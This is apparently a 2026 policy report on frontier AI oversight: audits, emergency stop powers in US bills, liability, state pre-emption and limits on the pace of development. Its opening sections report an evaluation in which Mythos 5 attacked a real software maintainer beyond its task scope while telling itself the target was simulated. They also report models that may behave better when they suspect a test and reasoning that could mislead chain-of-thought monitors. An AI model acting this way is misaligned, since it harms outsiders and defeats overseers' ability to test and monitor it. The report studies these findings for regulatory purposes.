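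After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would cause harm, although the size of the gap between their answers and actions depended on how the researchers worded the question. According to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the record, and Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

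An evaluator who only asked Mythos 5 about right and wrong would have been reassured by its answers. AISI needed a long and difficult task, the full chain of thought and a model without its cyber safeguards to find the problem. Few outside auditors will get all three unless a law or contract entitles them to it.

Järviniemi and colleagues call the model's behaviour a form of "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 often justified the attack by stating that the maintainer was simulated, and its bad arguments all supported that conclusion. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such files. The researchers suspect that training had favoured finishing the task, but they had no access to the training data and describe their evidence as indirect.

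This kind of reasoning can also mislead software that monitors models by reading their chain of thought. According to AISI's report, in a separate incident at Anthropic, one of the company's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. Anthropic says its internal systems would have caught the behaviour in the British test immediately.

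### When models recognise a test

AISI next ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, in which attacking an outsider was always out of scope. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the share in which it wrote in its chain of thought that its tool results were fake.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that its tool results were fake |
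|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Under 10% |

If a model recognises that it is being tested, the result can be distorted in either direction. The model might attack because it believes it is in a simulation where nobody can get hurt, so the test would exaggerate the danger. This may apply to Astra, although its attacks still broke the rules of the task. A model might also hold back because it suspects someone is checking its behaviour, which would make it look safer than it is.

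The second distortion is more worrying for a regulator. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Anthropic's newer models suspected such a test far more often and attacked far less. AISI can't tell whether these models are better behaved or just better at spotting the test.

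GPT-5.5's score of zero is not very reassuring either, because when the model gave up on an attack, the main reason in its chain of thought was a practical obstacle, such as failing to get the access it needed. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 mostly stopped for the same reason. A more capable model with the same inclinations might get past the obstacle, and AISI suggests that this could partly explain why attack rates rose from GPT-5.5 to Sol and then to Astra.

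These measurements depend on what the models wrote, so they could miss a model that recognised a test without mentioning it. They also depend on the method used, since one method gave 2% for Mythos 5 and another gave 45%. The findings also come only from cybersecurity challenges.

AISI recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model states that it is in a simulation. That seems right, because in July Mythos 5 made the same statement about a real person. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test should count for much less. Evaluators can make simulations more realistic, as AISI is trying to do, and compare the results with records of real use or evidence from inside the model.

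### Who audits the auditors

Under both the Accord and the Illinois law, the developer hires its own auditor. An auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, and this reason is stronger than usual in frontier AI because there are so few customers. A firm that specialises in auditing frontier models may lose a large part of its income if it loses one of the six signatories.

Financial auditors have faced a similar conflict of interest. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for consulting and other work. It approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed the following year. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and required a committee of independent directors to choose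 the auditor. The act also created a public board to inspect audit firms, but companies still pay for their own audits.

The Accord has an equivalent of the independent committee but not of the other two reforms. Its four layers don't prevent an auditor from also selling advice to the developer, and no public body inspects the auditors' work. Some auditors themselves want stricter rules. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by one of them, argues that a credible market would protect auditors who do the job properly from being undercut by those who don't. A regulator could go further than Sarbanes–Oxley by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a levy on all frontier developers.

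Government testers have a milder conflict of interest. AISI doesn't take a fee for a favourable result, but it needs developers to keep supplying models, chains of thought and versions without safeguards. It worked closely with Anthropic on the Mythos 5 investigation and still published findings that embarrassed the company, which is encouraging. Both organisations are giving METR access to records of their own incidents so that an outside group can check the conclusions.

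### Models in use before any test

A test before release may come months after the developer's staff have started using the model. The 30-day period in the American review ends when other trusted partners receive the model, so the review need not take place before internal deployment. The break-in at Hugging Face involved a model that OpenAI had not yet released, so a test shortly before release would have come too late to prevent it.

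The Accord formally covers these models, because its first layer applies to training. But the company does its own monitoring at that layer, and staff who find a problem still have to persuade their managers. According to Basu, The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Hashim and colleagues single out one of the three main bills in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, for putting government evaluators inside companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Models keep changing during training, so early test results can be out of date within weeks, and each test may delay the developer's research. Evaluators already inside the company could repeat short tests as training continues, which would be much harder for an outside team that has to negotiate access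 each time.

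## How a government could stop a model or penalise its developer

Even an evaluator working inside a company needs someone with the authority to act on any serious danger they find. The European Commission can order a model off the European market. No American statute gives an official that power over frontier models, but in June 2026 the US government used its export powers to shut off Anthropic's most advanced models.

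### The export-control order against Anthropic

On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) explains that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the order cut off customers' access to two Anthropic models in all. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day.

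So the government can act quickly without a dedicated law. But observers disagreed about how serious the vulnerability behind the order was, and Anthropic got no due process. Bullock, who works at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, argues that this is a problem even if the order was justified. Officials were apparently caught by surprise and improvised with powers that were not designed for frontier AI and may not have been legal.

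Export controls are also poorly suited to the danger. They restrict access by nationality, though an American can misuse a model as easily as a foreigner can. An order restricting foreign nationals lets a company's American staff keep using the model internally.

Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Trump administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. When a government shuts down a company it is in a dispute with, a published finding would help others tell whether its motive was safety or retaliation.

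### Who could order a stop

Six federal proposals would create a proper power to stop a model. None has become law.

| Proposal | Who decides | Ground for stopping a model | When the stop begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House bill, July) | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent risk of a catastrophe | When the developer receives the order |
| SAFE AI Act (House discussion draft) | Secretary of Commerce | Unacceptable danger before release, or a serious and immediate danger | Before release, or on an emergency order |
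| MONITOR Act (Senate bill) | New regulator in the Commerce Department | The model lacks approval | Automatically, until the regulator approves |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House bill) | Department of Homeland Security | A reported incident | After officials consult the Commerce Department and intelligence agencies |
| Draft by senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | The government, with powers still under discussion | The model is unsafe | Before release |
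| AEGIS Act (Anthropic's draft) | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of a catastrophe from one of three causes | When the judge orders it |

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out the procedure in the most detail. Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. Its definition of a catastrophe closely follows California's (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage).

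The secretary of commerce can begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explains in writing that the danger leaves no time. A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It expires after 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. The order also covers modified versions of the model and, by default, later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid the order by slightly retraining and renaming the model.

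The developer appeals first to the department that issued the order. The secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order, but can also choose the officer who hears the case. Courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which may overturn the order if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, judges mostly check the secretary's reasoning and do not decide how dangerous the model is. This is probably the right arrangement for an emergency, but a company could lose up to 45 days of sales because of an official's mistake before a judge reviewed it.

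FRONTIER would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This rule looks like a response to what happened in June, but it might not have prevented it, because whether the rule applies depends on the government's stated reason. An official who cited ordinary national security concerns rather than an imminent catastrophe could argue that export controls were still available.

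Anthropic's AEGIS Act, which the company shared with lawmakers in October, is much more restrictive. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that a model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk on the same scale from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Every other federal agency would lose the power to suspend a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out that no incident the leading laboratories have recently disclosed caused harm anywhere near these thresholds. The test concerns future harm, so this doesn't settle much, but it suggests that a judge would have few precedents to go on.

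The October draft is also milder than what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for in June. In an essay accompanying the company's Advanced AI Framework, he wrote that the release of models that fail high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. He wanted mandatory tests for cyber and biological risks, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic says the draft represents the framework's proposals.

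Under the AI Kill Switch Act, companies would have to report incidents within 15 days, and the Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or a shutdown. Companies would also have to keep the ability to shut their systems down, under rules due 90 days after the law passes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

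Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed letting the federal government block unsafe model releases, with companies able to challenge those decisions in federal court. As of mid-September, they had not published a bill and were still arguing over who should run the safety tests, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

### Approval before release

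An emergency order requires the government to show that a model is dangerous, whereas a licensing system requires the developer to satisfy the government before releasing a model. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would create a licensing system. Independent verification organisations would assess advanced models, and a new regulator would have to approve each one before release.

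Schiff bases his case for binding rules on competition between companies. He said in October that there was "too much profit motive, too much of a collective action problem" for companies to police themselves, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A company that delays a release for safety reasons loses customers to one that doesn't. If every company needs approval, that disadvantage mostly disappears within the United States.

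The SAFE AI Act combines the two methods. Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft on 2 December. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and government evaluators would work inside the companies. The secretary of commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous and would also have "targeted emergency authority", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues consider the bill the strongest of the three main ones, but warn that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. The emergency authority would be available almost at once.

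Some proposals go further and would license the company itself. Under Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, still only a framework, any AI company valued at $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress. The company would have to renew its charter every ten years, and its executives would certify compliance each quarter under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The framework doesn't define "AI company", so it's unclear how many firms would need one. Prior review also has some Republican support. In September 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would require testing by the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025).

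Licensing is difficult because a regulator has to decide what counts as safe enough, and evaluators have no common pass mark. A regulator under pressure could approve nearly everything, or it could hold back useful models for months because no test would fully reassure it. Emergency orders avoid most of this delay, but only by letting developers release models when the evidence is unclear.

### One finding under three bills

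Suppose a very large developer plans to release a model called Heron on 15 March. On 1 March an outside evaluator finds a simple trick that bypasses Heron's filters and lets the model guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus.

Under the July version of FRONTIER, everything depends on whether the evaluator considers the catastrophic risk imminent, which the bill defines as "present or impending". If so, the evaluator must refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, by 4 March. The secretary has no deadline and no duty to act. Say that a provisional order arrives on 8 March:

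- The release stops at once.
- The developer has until 18 March to ask for a hearing.
- If it asks on the last day, the secretary must decide by 17 April.
- The provisional order expires on 22 April, so the secretary needs to issue a final order before then.
- A final order issued on 20 April lasts until 19 July unless the secretary renews it, and the developer can now go to court.

The developer could end all this much sooner by fixing the filters, because the secretary must lift the order once its conditions are met.

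Suppose the evaluator thinks the safeguards have become inadequate but doesn't call the risk imminent. It has seven days to send a supplemental report to the developer and to the under secretary who would run the new system. If it takes all seven, the developer must tell the evaluator by 15 March what it intends to do, and the evaluator must give an opinion by 22 March. None of these deadlines delays the release, and the developer's formal response isn't due to the under secretary until 29 March, two weeks after the planned release date.

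The evaluator's standard may not help much either. FRONTIER's test is whether Heron's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a developer that expects enormous benefits can defend a fairly large risk. Evaluators must refer an imminent danger only if the developer took in over $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years. The secretary could still stop a smaller developer's model but would have to learn of the danger some other way.

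Under AEGIS, the evaluator would again have 72 hours, this time from the end of its assessment. Commerce Department lawyers would then have to decide whether to go to court, where they would need to convince a judge that the danger was imminent and large enough. American judges can issue temporary orders within days in urgent cases, so a well-prepared department might just get one before the release date. If the experts disagreed or the lawyers needed another week, Heron would come out on schedule.

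MONITOR is the simplest. Heron has no approval, so the developer can't release it on 15 March, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that harm is imminent. The developer fixes the filters and seeks approval again. But if the evaluator made a mistake, the developer also bears the cost of correcting it while competitors with approved models keep selling.

For this finding, MONITOR protects the public best, and FRONTIER does almost as well if the evaluator and the secretary are both willing to call the danger "imminent". AEGIS leaves the least time to act on a danger found shortly before release.

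### If the model stays inside the company

If the developer instead cancels the release and uses thousands of copies of Heron for its own research, MONITOR's approval requirement no longer applies, because there is no release to approve. The Kill Switch Act doesn't apply either, since it covers only systems that companies offer to third parties. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but it probably wouldn't have covered that attack, which began in an internal test with an unreleased model.

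FRONTIER's emergency orders explicitly cover development and internal use, but the finding needed to issue one would be harder to make. With Heron available only to employees, there is little danger of a novice using it to make a virus unless somebody steals the weights. The remaining risk is that Heron itself causes a catastrophe by attacking outside systems or escaping its developer's control. Evaluators have no agreed way to measure that risk, and the secretary would need to find that it was imminent. AEGIS would require the same sort of evidence to be presented to a judge.

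The SAFE AI Act deals with this case best, because government evaluators would test Heron before staff started using it and wouldn't have to wait for an emergency. They could also see whether the company obeyed an order. Forbidden internal use is harder to detect than a forbidden release, because a research team could keep using a model for weeks without anyone outside knowing. Whistleblowers could report it. AEGIS would protect them, according to Baker Botts, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no such protection in the July version of FRONTIER.

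### Fines and liability

The federal bills would penalise companies much more heavily than the states do. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about $27 million a day. Under FRONTIER, defying an emergency order would cost it up to $10 million a day for each violation. The Kill Switch Act sets a maximum of $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million for defying an emergency order. A company that believed it was about to build superintelligence first might still decide to pay. FRONTIER therefore adds up to ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully breaks an order, so executives would face a personal penalty that the company couldn't take on for them.

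Liability is a different kind of deterrent, which some people prefer to prior approval. The government lets companies release models without its approval, and people who are harmed can sue for compensation. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused a loss by that failure. Under strict liability for defective products, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, but must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm.

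Liability can be hard to prove against an AI developer. There is no settled standard of reasonable care for training a frontier model, and most of the evidence sits in the company's own records. If a criminal misused the model, the developer will blame the criminal. If the model acted on its own, lawyers may argue for years over whether that makes it defective.

Congress could make such cases easier to win. A draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would allow claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) explains that if a design was "manifestly unreasonable", the victim wouldn't have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which fits a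 victim like Hugging Face. The Senate negotiators are considering a duty to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks.

Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a proposal from October 2025, argues that new liability laws are unnecessary for now. American judges have developed negligence rules over centuries, and these already apply to AI, which lacks the legal shield that protects websites from claims over their users' posts. The proposal would require disclosure but leave the development of models unregulated. One advantage is that no official has to predict which model will cause harm. Developers know their models best, and the threat of a lawsuit gives them a reason to use that knowledge.

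That reason weakens once the possible harm exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a disaster has probability p, would cause harm H, and the developer's assets are worth A. Then:

Expected harm to society = p × H

Expected cost to the developer = p × (the smaller of H and A)

Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and could cause a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. A safety measure would cut the yearly probability of the disaster from 1% to 0.5%. This would save society an expected $5 billion a year (0.5% of $1 trillion) but save the developer only $250 million (0.5% of $50 billion). If the measure cost $1 billion a year, it would be worthwhile for society, but a developer that cared only about money would skip it.

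Compulsory insurance would help, because the insurer would have to pay more of the damage and would charge careless companies higher premiums. But insurers can go bankrupt too, and they have no record of past AI catastrophes on which to base premiums. The whole approach fails in the worst cases. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume somebody can pay for the harm afterwards, and that only regulation in advance works for harms nobody can pay for.

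Liability therefore suits break-ins, fraud and similar harms that a large company can afford to compensate. For the catastrophes in FRONTIER and AEGIS, liability can only supplement a government's power to stop the model. The July bill would even reduce liability for licensed evaluators, protecting them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The threat of losing their licence would have to keep evaluators careful instead.

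### Whether federal law should override the states

FRONTIER grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June that would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating" AI development for three years. The July bill would block only state requirements for developers to disclose information, undergo outside audits and report incidents concerning catastrophic risk. It dropped the three-year limit, making the pre-emption permanent. Trahan's office said the bill targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still protect children, enforce general laws and regulate how businesses use AI.

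Supporters of pre-emption want developers to follow one set of rules. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), promises a uniform standard that would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". The differences between states are rather small so far, since the three state laws copy much of their text from one another. Bullock argues more convincingly that states lack the staff and expertise to supervise frontier developers. He doubts that Illinois can keep its company-paid auditors strict, because the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules. A federal agency could set standards for auditors and take away their licences.

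Bullock still opposed the June draft as written, because it would pre-empt much more state law than its federal rules would replace. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office acknowledged that the draft would affect a California law on training-data summaries and parts of another on watermarks. Bullock would accept federal rules on audits, disclosure and incidents that replaced only state rules on the same subjects, and FRONTIER came much closer to that than the June draft did.

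The July text gives large developers at least a year to publish a safety framework under federal law, but its section on state laws contains no delay. Read literally, the text could stop California from enforcing its own framework rules before the federal ones begin. Congress could easily fix this gap by keeping state rules in force until the federal ones start.

Many state politicians don't want Washington to interfere. In June, 203 lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that the industry would use it in court to get state measures struck down. One signatory was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose frontier AI bill died after the White House told the state senate that it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In Congress, the conservative Republican Chip Roy called pre-emption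 a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Democrats have proposed the GUARDRAILS Act, which would repeal Trump's executive order against state AI laws, according to *Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs, McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation* from the Office of Rep. Don Beyer.

By November the main bills had moved towards the states' position. Trahan's revised FRONTIER would override weaker state laws and keep more protective ones, "to create a federal floor". Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. SAFE and MONITOR would also keep stronger state laws. AEGIS and the Senate negotiators' draft would still override some state laws, even though Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law".

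A federal floor would give companies less uniformity than they want, since California could always demand more. That seems a reasonable tradeoff while the federal rules are untested, because states could make up for weak rules and would have less reason to add anything if the rules proved strong.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when regulated companies shape the rules or the regulator to suit themselves. Critics accuse AI developers of this in two nearly opposite ways.

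Critics accuse the leading companies of wanting strict rules because small competitors can't afford to comply. Axios expected Amodei's June proposals to provoke this complaint about Anthropic. The usual reply is that the rules exempt small companies. Anthropic's framework covers only developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. FRONTIER's main duties start at $1 billion of spending on AI and $50 million of revenue over three years. The complaint is stronger in the case of a well-funded newcomer approaching the frontier, because the cost of audits could become the tollbooth that Khan warned about. A publicly funded evaluator would remove much of that cost.

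The other accusation is that developers offer weak rules to avoid stronger ones. The blogger thezvi said in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that AEGIS would override important state laws in exchange for some transparency and little enforcement. He read it as a sign that Anthropic was more worried about the government using its powers against Anthropic than about it being unable to enforce rules on everyone.

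Bullock was more generous, although he also thought AEGIS weaker than FRONTIER. He praised its provisions on auditors' access to information and pointed out that a president who disliked an AI company could abuse a shutdown power. Anthropic faced something like this in June. Sending the decision to a judge is a sensible response to that danger, but it doesn't explain why the draft gives officials almost no power to write detailed rules, which Bullock considers its other main weakness.

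Lobbyists would also have many opportunities to influence a law after it passed. The July version of FRONTIER requires rules on evaluators' conflicts of interest and a yearly report from Congress's auditors on whether evaluators are independent of the industry. But it lets the under secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds and never lower them. Developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computation, so a threshold that can only rise will tend to miss more of the models it was meant to cover. Letting the under secretary lower the thresholds too would be a simple improvement.

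## Limits on how fast AI may be developed

The powers described so far apply to one model at a time. While evaluators and officials argue about Heron, its developer may already be training Heron's successor. Some proposals would therefore limit how quickly developers improve their models, even if no model has failed a test. Supporters call this "pacing" the frontier.

### How much of the research AI already does

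The case for limiting the pace of AI development rests mainly on AI's growing role in AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this change within the company. Until 2023, its staff wrote their own code. They then began to paste in snippets from chatbots, and later let coding agents edit whole files. Agents now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The step Anthropic calls "closing the loop" would come when agents can build and train new models themselves.

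By May 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its internal repositories, up from single digits before early 2025, according to a summary by Fudan University. Engineers were merging about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. But the share of code a model writes is a poor measure of its contribution to research, because the model can write every line of an experiment that a human thought of. Anthropic tried to measure research more directly in a September post on the pace of AI development. Using ratings from its own models, it estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

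The evidence that this makes AI improve faster is mixed. The think tank IFP separates software engineering from "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth trying. Models are improving at both. On one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% in about the time that two human researchers took to improve it by 23%. On Anthropic's benchmarks, its Mythos models also follow a new, higher trend, but as of August the research group Epoch AI had found no recent speed-up in general capabilities. In November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its forecasts forward sharply, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research.

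If progress does accelerate, testing may not keep up. Suppose a thorough evaluation takes six weeks. If a new generation of models arrives every six months, the evaluator has more than four months to act on the results, but if one arrives every month, the developer will have replaced the model before the evaluation is finished. The new model may have the same faults, since a badly aligned model that helps with research could influence how the developer trains its successor.

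### What a limit could apply to

Training compute is the easiest thing to count. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest controlling how each company divides its compute. A company might have to use at least 70% to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else, including work on more capable models. It would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%, so competitors could copy any capability work it hid there. Auditors therefore wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research.

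A cap on the size of a single training run would be easier to get around than a limit on shares of total compute. Ord points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that developers can run models as part of a more complex training programme. For instance, a model could attempt millions of problems and the developer could train its successor on the best answers. A regulator who counted only the final run would miss most of that work. A company could still get around a limit on shares by renting chips through an affiliate, or by selling supposedly outside access to a friendly firm that does research for it.

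A regulator could instead limit the share of AI research that AI does. Auditors would then have to work out from the records when staff were using a model for AI research, even though the same coding agent might fix a billing page and a training script on the same day. A company could also keep humans nominally in charge by having someone approve every experiment without reading it.

Limiting the gain in capability per year would come closer to the real aim. Lifland and colleagues suggest a single measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, preferably with some private tests that companies can't prepare for. Developers normally want high scores, but under this rule they would want low ones, so they might train a model to underperform or test it without the tools it uses in practice. Also, a developer learns how much a model has improved only after training at least part of it, so the regulator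 could punish a jump in capability more easily than prevent one.

The last option is a waiting time before a new model may help build its successor. Lifland and colleagues would let companies do AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months ago. An auditor inside the company could check which models the research staff use. But a commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that it would be hard to say when training ends, since developers can keep adjusting a model after the main run. A developer could also make many small updates, none large enough to start a new wait.

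Lifland and colleagues see all these limits as stand-ins for a limit on risk itself. In their preferred system, independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the government might require each company to keep the existential risk it poses (roughly, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) below, for example, 1% per month. A company just under that limit would pose a risk of about 11% over a year, so a real law would need a far lower limit. Nobody can yet measure such a risk with any precision. Lifland and colleagues concede that risk assessment is subjective, which makes their system more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government than a rule about compute would be.

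### From the employees' letter to the SAFE AI Act

Pacing became a mainstream proposal on 28 July 2026, when 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signatories later passed 1,300. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, stressed that the signatories wanted the means to slow down later and were not yet asking for a slowdown.

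The letter did not say what pacing would involve. IFP proposes that the government decide in advance which kinds of automated research are dangerous and at what threshold. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute to safety research or to putting existing models to wider use. This should appeal to people who doubt that AI will ever improve itself quickly, because if they are right, the policy would never take effect.

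By September, some company leaders wanted to slow AI development soon. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI had already paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face break-in.

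In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the same month, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for his own change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, from which he learned what a group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet's hardware and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

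Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. Now researchers have plenty to study, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Under his plan, companies would first accept embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would next agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek wider coordination, including with China.

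Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, turned the plan into five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess their risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The fourth principle is "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait considerably, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. The fifth principle, pacing more generally, would require companies to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

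Anthropic has started with a self-imposed 14-day wait, which may grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Safety research is exempt, which is sensible but creates a loophole, because a better method for controlling a model can also make the model more useful. Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment.

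The SAFE AI Act, the House draft that would put government evaluators inside companies, is the first bill to deal directly with pacing, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would let CAISI make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The draft leaves the numbers to CAISI, which makes the rule easy to update but would also let a government that preferred speed set the bounds too high to slow anyone down. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, enough time for three generations of models at six months each, or nine at two months each.

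### What a 90-day wait would do

Suppose that each generation of models doubles some measure of capability. Suppose too that work on the next generation stops completely until the newest model is allowed to help. Counting 90 days as three months:

Generations per year = 12 ÷ (months to build a generation + 3)

If a generation takes six months to build, the wait reduces the number of generations a year from 2 to 1.3. If it takes two months, the number drops from 6 to 2.4. The wait therefore slows progress much more when AI research is fast. Even if AI could build its successor overnight, a developer could complete only about four generations a year. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

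In practice, researchers would keep working with the previous model during the wait, and the last row of the table assumes that they do so at half speed.

| | Yearly gain if a generation takes six months | Yearly gain if a generation takes two months |
|---|---|---|
| No wait | 4 times | 64 times |
| 90-day wait, work stops | 2.5 times | 5.3 times |
| 90-day wait, work continues at half speed | 3 times | 11 times |

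The doubling is arbitrary, but the columns can still be compared. With two-month generations and a 90-day wait, capability would still grow faster than with six-month generations and no wait. So the wait could prevent an explosion even though progress would still speed up. The limit of four generations a year also disappears once the older models can do the research nearly as well as the new one. Anthropic's 14-day wait would slow progress much less, from six generations a year to about 4.9.

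### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

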